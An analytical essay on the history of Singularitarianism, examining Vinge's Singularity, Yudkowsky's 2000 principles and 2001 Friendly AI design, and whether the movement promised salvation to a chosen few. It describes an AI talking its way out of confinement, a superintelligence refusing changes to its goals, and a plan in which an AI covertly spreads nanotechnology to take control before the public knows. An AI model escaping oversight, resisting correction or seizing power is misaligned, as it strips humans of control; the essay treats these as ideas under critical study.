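# Friendly AI, unfriendly AI, and whether Singularitarians promised salvation to a chosen few

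## Who the Singularitarians were and what counts as a promise of salvation

Singularitarianism was a movement to create minds more intelligent than any human through technology. It took shape around 2000 on internet mailing lists. Its members called the arrival of such minds the Singularity, and they called a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field a superintelligence. Many of them hoped the Singularity would end poverty, disease and even death. They also came to think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Critics have long compared these expectations to religion, and some have added that the movement promised salvation only to a chosen few.

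### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the movement its central idea. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at it in print. He set it out more fully ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

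Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might join so closely with their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Any of these would start the same runaway process, because designing better minds takes intelligence. A mind that is better at it than people are can design its own successor, which can design the next one sooner. The statistician I. J. Good had made this argument about machines in the 1960s and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge used the word "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the world stop working and "a new reality rules".

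Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide from the movement's early years, put the runaway into simple arithmetic. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then designs the next one in half the time. If the first redesign takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, and the whole endless series fits into two years:

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

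The sum comes out this way only if each redesign is no harder than the last, and Worley gives no reason to expect that. Vinge had considered how the process might fail. He thought that if people could not automate the design work behind better hardware, the growth curves would flatten in the early 2000s, leaving the world with very powerful machines that never woke up.

But Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity if it was possible. Each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a government that bans one leaves it to a rival. He also doubted that the machine could be kept confined. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He did not trust built-in rules either, because rules strict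 enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would build a less restricted one.

Vinge thought that what came next might be wonderful or fatal. He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility and thought there might be worse ones, because a superhuman civilisation could still have uses for minds of human ability, much as people have uses for animals. In the best case he described, humans would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe lasts, while people who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly. He found even this troubling, because a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might end up feeling little kinship with the person it had once been.

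The worry about a chosen few already appears in this essay. Vinge had hoped that enhancing human beings would be safer than building AI from nothing, until an informal reviewer pointed out that enhancing individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". He agreed, writing that people are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition and that a mind built from scratch might turn out much more benign.

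### The people and the word

Vinge's idea appealed most to the Extropians, a branch of transhumanism. Transhumanists want to use science and technology to carry intelligent life beyond its present human form. The philosopher Max More, who led the Extropy Institute, kept a lexicon of the group's vocabulary. The version that More (2001) posted to its mailing list defines an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome human limits and live indefinitely. The list dates from 1991, according to the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2019), and its members used it for argument as much as for enthusiasm. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity there for about two weeks, and Vinge took part.

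Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believed in the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who had taken part in the 1998 debate, wanted a stricter definition. He recalls, in a passage quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, that he asked Plus for ownership of the word and Plus agreed. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a manifesto dated 1 January 2000, defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end", so believing that it will happen was no longer enough. The definition also excluded people who wanted a Singularity only for themselves.

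On the same day, in a post headed *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians how open-source AI development might lead to the Singularity, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon. According to a note later added to *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was created in July 2000, and much of the plan has been obsolete since then. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, which became the movement's centre.

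Jokes about religion began almost at once. That September, when members were discussing whether "Singularians" might be a better name, one proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000) answered, "This is not a cult", in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*, and added that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. His disclaimer is evidence of how he wanted the group to work, but it doesn't show how much deference he received.

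Worley's FAQ gives a fair idea of what Singularitarians expected. They foresaw an end to pain and suffering, with everyone free to live forever or to die when they chose, and they expected the Singularity some time between the present and about 2030. Because superintelligence would solve other problems faster than people could, they proposed to work only on the technologies that led to it and postpone everything else. Worley also admitted that nobody really knew what life would be like afterwards, which follows from Vinge's definition but fits poorly with the promise of something close to Utopia.

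The word soon took on broader meanings. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast the Singularity for about 2045, applied "Singularitarian" to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. People could meet that definition without working to bring the Singularity about. Others used the term for everyone who predicts a Singularity, and LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* records Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". By the time of Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014), few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians, although Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* is by someone who has the label on a business card.

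The institute also dropped the word. It sold its annual conference and the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a separate Silicon Valley venture, according to *The Singularity Wars*, and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which it still uses. On his own website, Yudkowsky now tells readers to forget the term because of the "unsavory connotations" it has picked up. Readers therefore need to know who made a statement about "Singularitarians", and when, before using it as evidence for or against anyone. For example, a critic of Kurzweil's readers in 2008 may be describing people who never fit the 2000 definition.

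### Friendly and unfriendly AI

A Friendly AI, with a capital F, is one whose goals are reliably good for humanity and stay so as it improves itself. Yudkowsky coined the phrase as a technical term, and it doesn't require the AI to have a friendly manner. Keeping the goals stable matters because Singularitarians expected to start with a seed AI, a program built to understand and improve its own design, and many of them expected a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability too fast for people to correct mistakes.

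An unfriendly AI is a superintelligence without such goals. It need not be hostile, since a machine that is indifferent to people can destroy them while doing something else. Worley imagined an AI whose makers told it to love its creator, and which turned the universe into copies of that creator. He called such a machine "dumb" and was more afraid of an "evil" AI that would seize all matter for its own use, but both fit the definition.

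Researchers today rarely use either term. They speak of alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that its makers or humanity intend, and would call an unfriendly AI misaligned.

### Three religious words

Critics of the movement borrow from the study of religion, and they do not always keep the borrowed terms apart.

Millenarianism is the belief that a sudden and total change will soon turn the present world into a perfect one. For example, Christians who read the Book of Revelation as a timetable for their own day expect war, deception and disaster, then the return of Christ, a last judgement, and a new heaven and earth. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, follows a scholarly handbook in keeping "millenarian" for expectations that include a catastrophe and using "millennialist" for those in which the perfect world arrives more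 gently.

People with a messianic belief expect a particular saviour to bring the change about. Thelot's example is Simon bar Giora, who led Jewish rebels against Rome in the first century and whose victories persuaded some that he might begin the Messianic Age, a time of universal peace. If the change is technological, the saviour could be a machine or the person who builds it.

The elect are the people chosen to be saved while others are not. Calvinist churches teach that God chose them before creating the world and that they did nothing to earn it.

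A forecast can have one of these features without the others. In his essay, Vinge expects a sudden and total change within a lifetime, which is half of the millenarian pattern, but he gives no assurance that the new world will be good and names no saviour or elect.

### What to ask of each forecast

Resemblance to a religion does not show that a forecast is false, and it does not show that anyone was left out. Whether a forecast offered salvation to a chosen few depends on the answers to five more specific questions:

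1. What does it promise?
2. To whom?
3. On what condition: belief, membership, money, talent, or only being alive?
4. Who brings the good outcome about?
5. What happens to everyone else?

Most of the dispute is about the third. A forecast that people will be saved for believing, or for belonging to the right group, comes closest to the charge, because it excludes outsiders for being outsiders. If longer life goes first to those who can pay for it, the result may be very unjust, but they benefit because of their money rather than a doctrine, and a change in price or policy could extend the benefit to more people. Thelot's own complaint, that only people with access to the right tools would ascend, is about this second kind of exclusion.

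Requiring people to be alive to receive salvation excludes everyone who dies too early. This mattered a great deal to the Extropians. More's lexicon has an entry for "biostasis", the preservation of a body until medicine can revive it, and another for "universal immortalism", the view that science could eventually bring back even the dead whom nobody had preserved.

Vinge's best case illustrates how to apply these questions. People who become more than human live immensely long lives and keep growing, while those who remain unaltered are treated kindly. Neither outcome depends on belief or membership. Ordinary human competition brings about the Singularity, although Vinge thought people could still influence its starting conditions. He does not say who could get the enhancements, and this omission allows for the elite his reviewer describes. In his worst case, nobody is spared, including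 the builders.

The fourth question, who brings the outcome about, should be kept separate from the second, who benefits from it. Chosen beneficiaries are people who would receive the good outcome while others would not. Chosen agents are people who believe it falls to them to bring the outcome about, whoever benefits. Jonah, in the Hebrew Bible, is a chosen agent whose task benefits strangers. God sends him to warn the city of Nineveh, and spares the inhabitants when they repent.

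In his FAQ, Worley comes close to saying that some people are chosen to do the work but no one is chosen to benefit. He writes that Singularitarians are looking for people who can help, ideally by writing the seed AI, and are not interested in spreading their ideas to everyone. The workers are selected for talent, but the benefits are for people in general, and readers who are frightened by the prospect may go on living "Singularity free" while others transcend. An early version of the Alignment Forum's entry makes a similar defence against the charge of religion, that unbelievers suffer no penalty and believers gain no additional long-term benefit.

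The two roles can still overlap. Whoever builds the first superintelligence chooses its goals, or tries to, and so could keep the benefits whatever the manifesto promised. Agents can also benefit long before any Singularity, through donations, status and a sense of purpose. A sincere promise to share with everyone is good evidence against a doctrine of salvation for a chosen few, but it doesn't explain what would make the builders keep that promise.

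## The Singularitarian Principles of 2000, which rejected a Singularity for the few

In the Singularitarian Principles, Yudkowsky refused to call anyone who wanted a private Singularity a Singularitarian, which is the most direct answer to the charge that Singularitarians promised salvation to a chosen few. But he also offered endless life as the prize, asked religious believers to keep their interpretations quiet, and was prepared to see humanity die if it created something better in the process.

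Some months after publishing the principles, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he could see they needed revision, and the revised version is dated 19 April 2001. The day before, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had announced a very long paper on how to make an AI benevolent. The timing probably explains why the revised principles mention Friendly AI as a recent invention, amid arguments that seem to predate it. On his website, Yudkowsky now calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". The principles are therefore good evidence of what the movement's founder wanted in its first two years, but not of what he thinks today.

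### The nine principles

Yudkowsky called four of the principles definitional, meaning that a person had to meet them to be a Singularitarian. The other five were descriptive. Most Singularitarians agreed with them, but a member could reject them.

| Principle | Kind | What Yudkowsky meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Definitional | The prospect of greater-than-human intelligence is at the centre of a Singularitarian's ideals. |
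| Activism | Definitional | Singularitarians work to bring the Singularity about and don't just expect it. |
| Ultratechnology | Definitional | The Singularity is a natural event that people cause with technology. |
| Globalism | Definitional | Singularitarians want a Singularity for humanity at large and will share the fate of the majority. |
| Apotheosis | Descriptive | The Singularity might give every human being endless life and growth. |
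| Solidarity | Descriptive | Humanity's best chance of survival is to create superintelligence quickly. |
| Intelligence | Descriptive | Greater minds may understand right and wrong better than people do, so intelligence comes before any ideology. |
| Independence | Descriptive | Each Singularitarian pursues the goal personally and needs nobody's permission. |
| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Singularitarians do not try to stop other people from developing technology. |

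The definitions leave a lot of room for disagreement about what will happen. One person might expect faster economic growth to end poverty and hunger, and another might expect every human to become a godlike being with a private network of universes. Yudkowsky thought both should divide their efforts in roughly the same way. He was stricter about effort. On his rough scale for Activism, people who help when a chance comes up score 25 per cent, those who look for chances score 50, and those who plan and create them score 80. Members who do more are better Singularitarians, but the principles offer them no larger share of the result.

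### Globalism

Under the principle of Globalism, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that the first group to develop the key technology would control the universe while everyone else went on scratching out a living or died. He also called it a mistake to think that a person's fate would depend on their ideological convictions or natural talents, an idea very close to a doctrine of the elect.

He then said that Singularitarians who disagreed with him about the facts had to be willing to share whatever fate they expected for most of humanity. They could be "in it for the godhood" as long as they believed that everyone else could have godhood too, and if they expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity, they had to expect to die as well. He did not ask for altruism. He pointed out that a libertarian may have entirely selfish reasons for wanting liberty for a whole society, but someone who wants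 liberty only for himself might as well support a dictatorship. Similarly, he used the term "posthumanist" for a person who hopes to be the first to move their mind into a computer and to leave the rest of humanity behind.

Yudkowsky also considered the movement's reputation. He thought people who wanted a private Singularity might well take over the idea, and that the public would then be right to call Singularitarians Nazis.

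The rule is weakest in the case that matters most, when a Singularitarian believes that the first group to build AI will control the universe. Yudkowsky then asks only that they be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian build it. This would stop members from fighting each other for control, but it does nothing for the billions of people outside the group. He may have assumed that any true Singularitarian would share the benefits, but someone who had gained control of the universe could keep everything, and the only penalty would be no longer counting as a Singularitarian.

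### Would great power treat everyone alike?

Yudkowsky expected equal treatment because of the size of the forces involved. Differences between people matter when the forces acting on them are of roughly human size, as when a rich person outbids a poor one or a clever person outwits a slow one. He expected the Singularity to release forces so much larger that differences of ideology "wouldn't raise a blip". He compared these forces to a tidal wave washing across a pond and to a billionaire buying a pair of shoes.

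Yudkowsky's tidal wave analogy fits his argument because a big enough wave drowns strong and weak swimmers alike. But a superintelligence, unlike a wave, would choose what to do, and greater power makes it easier to treat people differently. His billionaire analogy illustrates this better than he intended. The billionaire can buy shoes for every child in town or only for his own children, and because the cost is trivial to him either way, what he does depends on whom he cares about.

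How an AI treats people would also depend on its goals. An AI that was indifferent to people might well kill everyone, including its builders, while one that cared about everyone would try to share the benefits. But the argument from size does not rule out builders giving an AI the goal of serving them alone, in which case its great power would make their advantage harder to undo.

Yudkowsky writes that in the "Friendly AI" version of the Singularity, the enormous force "might still respect the choices of individual humans", and that if it did, it would respect everyone's. Whether it did would then depend on design. He also calls the argument his personal opinion and accepts that if the facts show that the first group "will win all the marbles", Singularitarians must accept them.

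He may have felt safe relying on size because he also thought that a superintelligent mind would probably be a super-ethical one. In the passage on Apotheosis, he recalls having once been sure of this. If every superintelligence works out what is right and does it, and what is right doesn't favour its builders, then even selfish builders can't turn it to their own advantage. This would be a much better argument for Globalism than the tidal wave. But by 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treated benevolence as something that designers have to produce.

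Yudkowsky's later views make the builders even more important. He argues on his website that a mind able to rewrite itself will tend to keep the goals it started with, so the first such mind may determine the future. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he treats an unfriendly AI as the default result and a Friendly one as something that takes deep insight to build. Someone must then decide whose wishes a Friendly AI should serve, and Yudkowsky (2004) tried to do this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The possibility of one group winning everything came up again in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued about how fast an AI might improve itself. The economist Robin Hanson gave the example of an imaginary company, UberTool, that gets far enough ahead to "take over the world".

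### Apotheosis, and the request for silence about religion

Apotheosis means becoming a god, and Yudkowsky used the word for the best future he could imagine. In that future, every human being would live forever and keep growing in mind, intelligence and strength of personality. He set no condition of belief, membership or money, so the only people left out would be those who died before it came.

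Parts of the passage read like a sermon. Yudkowsky wrote that he liked to think of himself as on track to heal the planet by solving all its problems, from child abuse and poverty to old age and death. He wanted unhappy people everywhere to know that somebody was working to end their suffering. "It can never be a promise", he added, and he meant the warning seriously, because he had just described a future in which superintelligences have no reason to be fond of people and break them up for spare atoms. Yet a few sentences later he assured the reader that "we will have that knowledge and that power". He was more confident that humanity would gain the means to end suffering than that it would succeed.

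Yudkowsky was also already benefiting from the work. He wrote that he could look any abused child or starving beggar in the eye, and that he lived without the background guilt that other people in rich countries feel. He told his readers that all it took was trying to help save the world. Anyone who joined the effort could have this relief at once, even if the Singularity never came, but only those who joined could have it.

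He expected people to connect the Singularity with religion, and he wrote the principle of Ultratechnology to keep the two apart. He explained that anything people do by pressing a button is technology and anything they do by chanting a spell is magic, and he classed the Singularity as technology. Anyone who believed it was also the Christian Armageddon or the Hindu Age of Kali could think so, "as long as you keep quiet about it". He immediately wondered whether this was too strong and offered a milder rule. Believers should say that the Singularity will *trigger* Armageddon, and if Armageddon is what they want, they should call themselves Armageddonists. Ideally they would mention such beliefs once at most.

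There is little sign that Yudkowsky was hiding a doctrine of his own, though the request looks bad in a movement that critics accuse of being a religion in disguise. He was afraid that going public would attract "a lot of loonies", and he wanted to keep prophecy out of the engineering. He did not object to technopagans helping, since the Singularity belonged to humanity. He also rejected destiny, unlike those who read Revelation as a timetable, because an event that people have to bring about is not fated. Still, the distinction between buttons and spells only concerns how the change comes about. A person can hope for eternal life from a machine as fervently as from God, and critics who compare the movement to religion usually have in mind what its members hope for and how soon they expect it.

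### Why delay looked costly

Yudkowsky thought that humanity should create the Singularity as fast as possible. One reason was the number of people who were dying in the meantime, which he put at 150,000 a day:

$$150{,}000 \times 365 \approx 55\ \text{million a year}$$

If the Singularity would end death, a ten-year delay would mean almost 550 million more deaths. This mattered to Yudkowsky personally, because all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted them to stay alive until Apotheosis. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he imagined the daily death toll coming to a "screeching halt" once a superintelligence took charge.

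The sum leaves out any risk that haste might add. *The Plan* gives the world's population as six billion, so about 0.9 per cent of humanity died each year. If an extra year of careful work reduced the chance of an AI killing everyone by more than 0.9 percentage points, waiting would save more lives than would be lost during the delay, even counting only people who were already alive.

But Yudkowsky believed that waiting was itself dangerous. He feared nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, because he expected armies to use it. If things continued as they were, he put the even-odds date for nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier, for AI at about 2020, and for the copying of human minds into computers at about 2040. Without intervention, he expected nanotechnological weapons to arrive before AI and destroy the world. The only hope he saw was to bring AI forward by ten years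 or more.

He explained his reasoning with a simple method. For each action, list the futures it could lead to, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. In his example, one action leads to a nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent, while another lowers these figures to 20 and 45. Suppose that the war is worth 0, the Singularity is worth 1, and a future with neither is worth $r$. The safer action is better only if

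$$0.45 + 0.35r > 0.50 + 0.20r, \quad \text{that is, if } r > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

So the choice depends on how much a person values the world going on much as it is. Yudkowsky didn't think it could go on for long. He wrote that life as people knew it would end either when they blew themselves up or when they invented better minds. Anyone who believes this will give $r$ a low value and accept more risk for the sake of speed. He admitted that he had never done the arithmetic and had relied on rough comparisons. His dates were no better than guesses, and 2010 passed without nanotechnological weapons.

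Yudkowsky did not want governments to slow nanotechnology down either. Under Nonsuppression, he argued that a ban in democratic countries would leave the field to rogue states and terrorists, and that politicians who learned to regulate nanotechnology would soon regulate AI. He also worried about feuds, since for everyone who loved AI and feared nanotechnology there was probably someone who felt the opposite. If each side tried to stop the other, neither would make progress.

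### The Shiva-Singularity

Under "Solidarity", Yudkowsky asks what Singularitarians should do if they knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He calls this outcome a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and says that it might still be "a goal that all of humanity could share". He thought dying while creating something better was much less pointless than dying of old age or in a war, though he much preferred Apotheosis.

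The passage does not promise salvation to a chosen few, because he lists himself and all other Singularitarians among the dead. It is disturbing because a few people would choose a fate that everyone would suffer. He supposes that all of humanity *could* share the goal, but people who did not share it would have no way to refuse. Under Independence, the last Singularitarian on Earth would carry on without anyone's permission, and under Nonsuppression the movement opposed laws that might stop Singularitarians.

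The passage also assumes that a superintelligence would be better than the people it replaced. Yudkowsky soon came to believe that a very intelligent machine could have worthless goals, in which case humanity would die for nothing. He eventually gave up the argument for speed as well and called for a halt to developing superintelligence.

Some critics consider Yudkowsky's hopeful future little better than the Shiva-Singularity. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* argues that the utopia he and his co-author Nate Soares still envision would almost certainly mean the extinction of our species. In the principles, at least, each person survives Apotheosis and becomes something more than human, whereas each person dies in a Shiva-Singularity. The critic has a point if the species itself matters most, and a stronger one if people who wanted to stay as they were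 had to change or make way for others.

### Who was to do the work

*The Plan to Singularity* was much more selective about who would bring about the Singularity than the principles were about who would benefit from it. In it, Yudkowsky called for brilliant programmers, at least one very rich donor, and politicians who would leave the project alone. He hoped the institute would become the "Silicon Crusade", the favourite charity of every technology millionaire, and estimated that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one useful recruit. He wrote that most people kept humanity going by running the factories and so on, but somebody had to be trying to win, and "That's us."

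This language casts Singularitarians as chosen agents, although he tried to keep it from turning into snobbery. He warned them not to think themselves superior to other programmers on the project, because their beliefs didn't make them any good at writing code. He also held that if a member and an outsider disagreed about the design, the project should go with whoever was right.

The public had almost no role. Yudkowsky asked whether it was ethical to leave "the average guy" out of humanity's victory and decided that the question was "somewhat moot", since everyone would hear about the Singularity eventually. He held that articles for beginners must not contain lies but could leave out the more frightening possibilities. He thought that maybe the movement should reach the Singularity without a public debate if it could. In his scenario, the institute quietly rents a supercomputer and the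 AI on it surpasses human intelligence. The AI then develops nanotechnology, probably within days, and microscopic machines spread across the world in secret. People find out only once there are enough of these machines to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.

He was less definite here about sharing the Singularity than he was under Globalism. He defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He thought most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, so billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure". If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space to save some fraction of humanity. Even then, he put the survival of the species ahead of the survival of individuals, including himself and his allies.

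Yudkowsky wrote that the person to decide what the AI should want was "Well, me, of course", and then, more generally, whoever knew most about the AI. He would not leave the decision to the institute's board, a vote among Singularitarians or a vote of the whole planet. He distrusted anyone with that much power, and he wanted the institute's code and accounts to be open so that its engineers could leave and start again if the board interfered. He thought the deep questions about the Singularity were engineering questions, and that politics would only make the answers worse.

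This puts a great deal of trust in the engineers. They may know best how to give an AI a goal, but that doesn't qualify them to choose one for everyone else. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, by contrast, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) expected superintelligence to bring "a host of political challenges".

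## Creating Friendly AI of 2001, which divided the future into two outcomes

In 2000, Yudkowsky stopped assuming that a superintelligence would automatically be good. He came to expect that the Singularity would go very well or very badly, depending on how people built the first superintelligence. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design for a benevolent superintelligence.

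### How goodness stopped being automatic

The view he gave up combines two claims. The first is that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and the second is that a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover those truths and act on them. If the second claim is wrong, a superintelligence could understand morality perfectly and still not act on it.

In September 2000, the Extropians were discussing why an AI would want to be friendly. Michael Lorrey thought it would realise that it owed its existence to humans, learn how markets work, and help people in return for processing power and freedom. He also thought that if a machine turned out to be psychopathic, its overseers could put it down. Yudkowsky replied that Lorrey was assuming a desire for independence without explaining how the AI would acquire one. Evolution gave humans their desires, he argued, and an AI would not inherit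 them just because humans had made it.

This argument implies that an AI has no natural urge to rebel against its makers or thank them, so any goals it has must come from how they built it. Yudkowsky also thought it absurd to talk of putting down a superintelligence "like some kind of wounded pet". People would have to make such decisions before the machine became more intelligent than they were.

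Two months later, on 6 November, Yudkowsky wrote that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. He wrote that he had got over this and now tried to explain everything about Friendliness in terms of cause and effect. He did not argue that morality wasn't objective, and he didn't need to, because a fair chance that goodness is not automatic means that somebody has to build it in.

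*Creating Friendly AI* seems to have grown out of a section on Friendly AI that Yudkowsky was writing for a longer work about programming a transhuman mind. By the time the finished version came out, on 15 June 2001, he was describing the stakes as equal and opposite. Success could do unlimited good and failure unlimited harm, and both would grow the further into the future one looked.

### What a Friendly AI had to do

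Under Yudkowsky's definition, an AI advanced enough to make real-world plans is Friendly if its actions benefit humans and don't harm them. The definition covers both a program that runs a city's traffic and a superintelligence that manages all the matter in the solar system. His quick summary for human readers included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The summary doesn't require people to hold any belief or belong to any group to benefit, and the word "involuntary" leaves them free to choose death.

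He ruled out some easy ways of making an AI safe. Designers could not rely on limits to its intelligence or on false beliefs, because an AI that kept improving would outgrow both. He also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force, much as Vinge had doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He called this assumption "conservative", roughly as an engineer would use the word for designing a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Without those protections, safety would depend on the AI's own goals.

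### Goals that the AI can correct

An ordinary program can't be wrong about its goal, because its goal is whatever the programmers typed. If they typed the wrong thing, a cleverer program will only pursue it more effectively. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its stated goal as a possibly mistaken description of something outside itself, an approach he called "external reference semantics". What the programmers tell the AI is then evidence about what they were trying to describe, which the AI can weigh against other evidence.

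He illustrated the difference between a goal and the wish behind it with an imaginary planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left. Both parties want fewer accidents because they value human life, so their disagreement is about a fact.

Suppose that Dexter programmers tell a Friendly AI to direct all cars to the right, and that on their word it puts the odds at 9 to 1 that the right is safer. It then compares accident records from similar towns and finds a pattern that is twenty times as likely if the left is safer. (The numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the new odds in favour of the right are

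$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{9}{20},$$

which is a probability of 9/29, or about 31 per cent. The AI should now send cars to the left, or at least tell its programmers why they should. A machine whose final goal was "cars on the right" could read the same records, understand them equally well, and carry on as before.

Accident records can't correct every mistake. If the programmers told the AI only to minimise accidents, it might forbid driving altogether. To catch this mistake, the AI has to work out why they gave it that goal. They wanted fewer accidents because they cared about people, who also need to get to work, so a ban on driving would defeat their purpose. Yudkowsky called this part of the design "causal validity semantics", and it requires the AI to model the process that produced its goals and judge whether each step was a good reason for the next. A typing error,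 for example, explains why an instruction is there but gives no reason to follow it.

Yudkowsky wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was. If a later researcher published a better philosophy as *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI would be wise enough to redesign itself accordingly. He thought it could use the standards people use to choose between moralities as they grow up, such as consistency, freedom from obvious bias, and "observer symmetry", which roughly means that a principle should not depend on who applies it.

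Observer symmetry would count against an AI that served only its makers, but the makers have to build it in. The design assumes programmers who mean well but may be mistaken. In his September post, Yudkowsky had told them to make their own altruism as rational and consistent as they could before they started. The design gives the rest of humanity much less protection from programmers who deliberately set out to benefit only themselves.

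### Why it would stay Friendly

An AI that can rewrite its own code could also delete its Friendliness. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explained with a story about Gandhi why it would not choose to. If somebody offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Similarly, an AI judges a proposed change to itself by the goals it has now. If $U$ measures how well the future meets its present goals, it makes the change only if

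$$E[U \mid \text{change}] > E[U \mid \text{no change}].$$

As long as the AI still cares about human life, a change that would make it stop caring scores badly on this test. So the AI doesn't need a separate conscience to hold it back from what it would rather do.

The argument depends on the AI predicting correctly what each change will do. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it might have to make a million changes in a row without a single catastrophic one. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, the chance of getting through them all would be

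$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 0.37.$$

To be 99 per cent sure of success, the AI would need a failure rate of about one in a hundred million. They hoped for strong guarantees about the AI's motives because chips run code with almost perfect predictability, but their only existing examples were toy systems.

Stable goals also look dangerous if they are wrong from the start. The same authors pointed out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They wanted a machine that would change its values for good reasons and resist changing them for bad ones, which is why the revisable goals of 2001 matter. An AI that protects the wording of its goal will also protect any mistake in it, whereas an AI that protects what the wording was meant to describe can correct the mistake without treating the correction as a corruption of its goal, like Gandhi's pill.

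But the Gandhi argument applies just as well to an unfriendly AI, which would have the same reason to refuse a change that made it Friendly. People would therefore have little chance to correct an AI that started out unfriendly.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written his own book on safe AI, thought the institute had left out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) quoted the institute's position from *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky expected any attempt to get Congress to regulate AI to produce "completely unworkable" rules. He also thought regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendly AI properly.

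Hibbard replied that researchers wouldn't make the choice. He expected the dangerous machines to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments, which would give the machines goals of profit or military power. A well-meaning researcher might have the crucial idea on a five-thousand-dollar computer, but a rich organisation could buy it, hire its author or read about it. A government could also seize it, as he said had happened to research on codes in the 1970s. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force these organisations to protect everyone's interests, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

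He also found that the design had no rigorous standard for its most important terms, such as "valid" and "good" reasons for changing a goal, "mistaken" goals and "programmers' intentions". Whoever paid the programmers could therefore decide what counted as a mistake.

The institute's fullest definition of Friendliness tried to exclude the makers' private preferences. As Hibbard summarised it, the AI would study most of humanity and separate what everyone shares (the "panhuman" layer) from traits that vary around an average and from individual personality. It would then work towards an ideal altruism using only the first two layers. This answers the charge that the finished AI would favour a few. But Hibbard objected that an AI could carry out such a study only after it had become superintelligent, and until then it would be learning from values its builders had picked.

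Hibbard was right about who would own the machines. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes leading AI research as controlled by companies like Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, with backing from banks, investors and government agencies. Hibbard's remedy does not solve the engineering problem, because developers could be legally required to build an AI that protects everyone and still not know how. Both the law and the engineering are necessary, and the institute moved partly towards his position. By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted research on international cooperation to avoid an arms race, though they still expected a restrictive global treaty to be difficult to enforce.

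As the argument became bitter, Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for democracy and compared it with the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity while despising ordinary people. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who admired *Creating Friendly AI*, suggested more calmly that the dispute came from a disagreement about how quickly the Singularity would develop. Voters and regulators could shape it if it took decades, but if it took a weekend, only the work that engineers had already done would matter.

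### Why only two outcomes

The belief that the future will be either wonderful or fatal assumes that AI will advance quickly, that one AI will dominate, and that very few possible goals are good. Each premise excludes a different kind of middle outcome.

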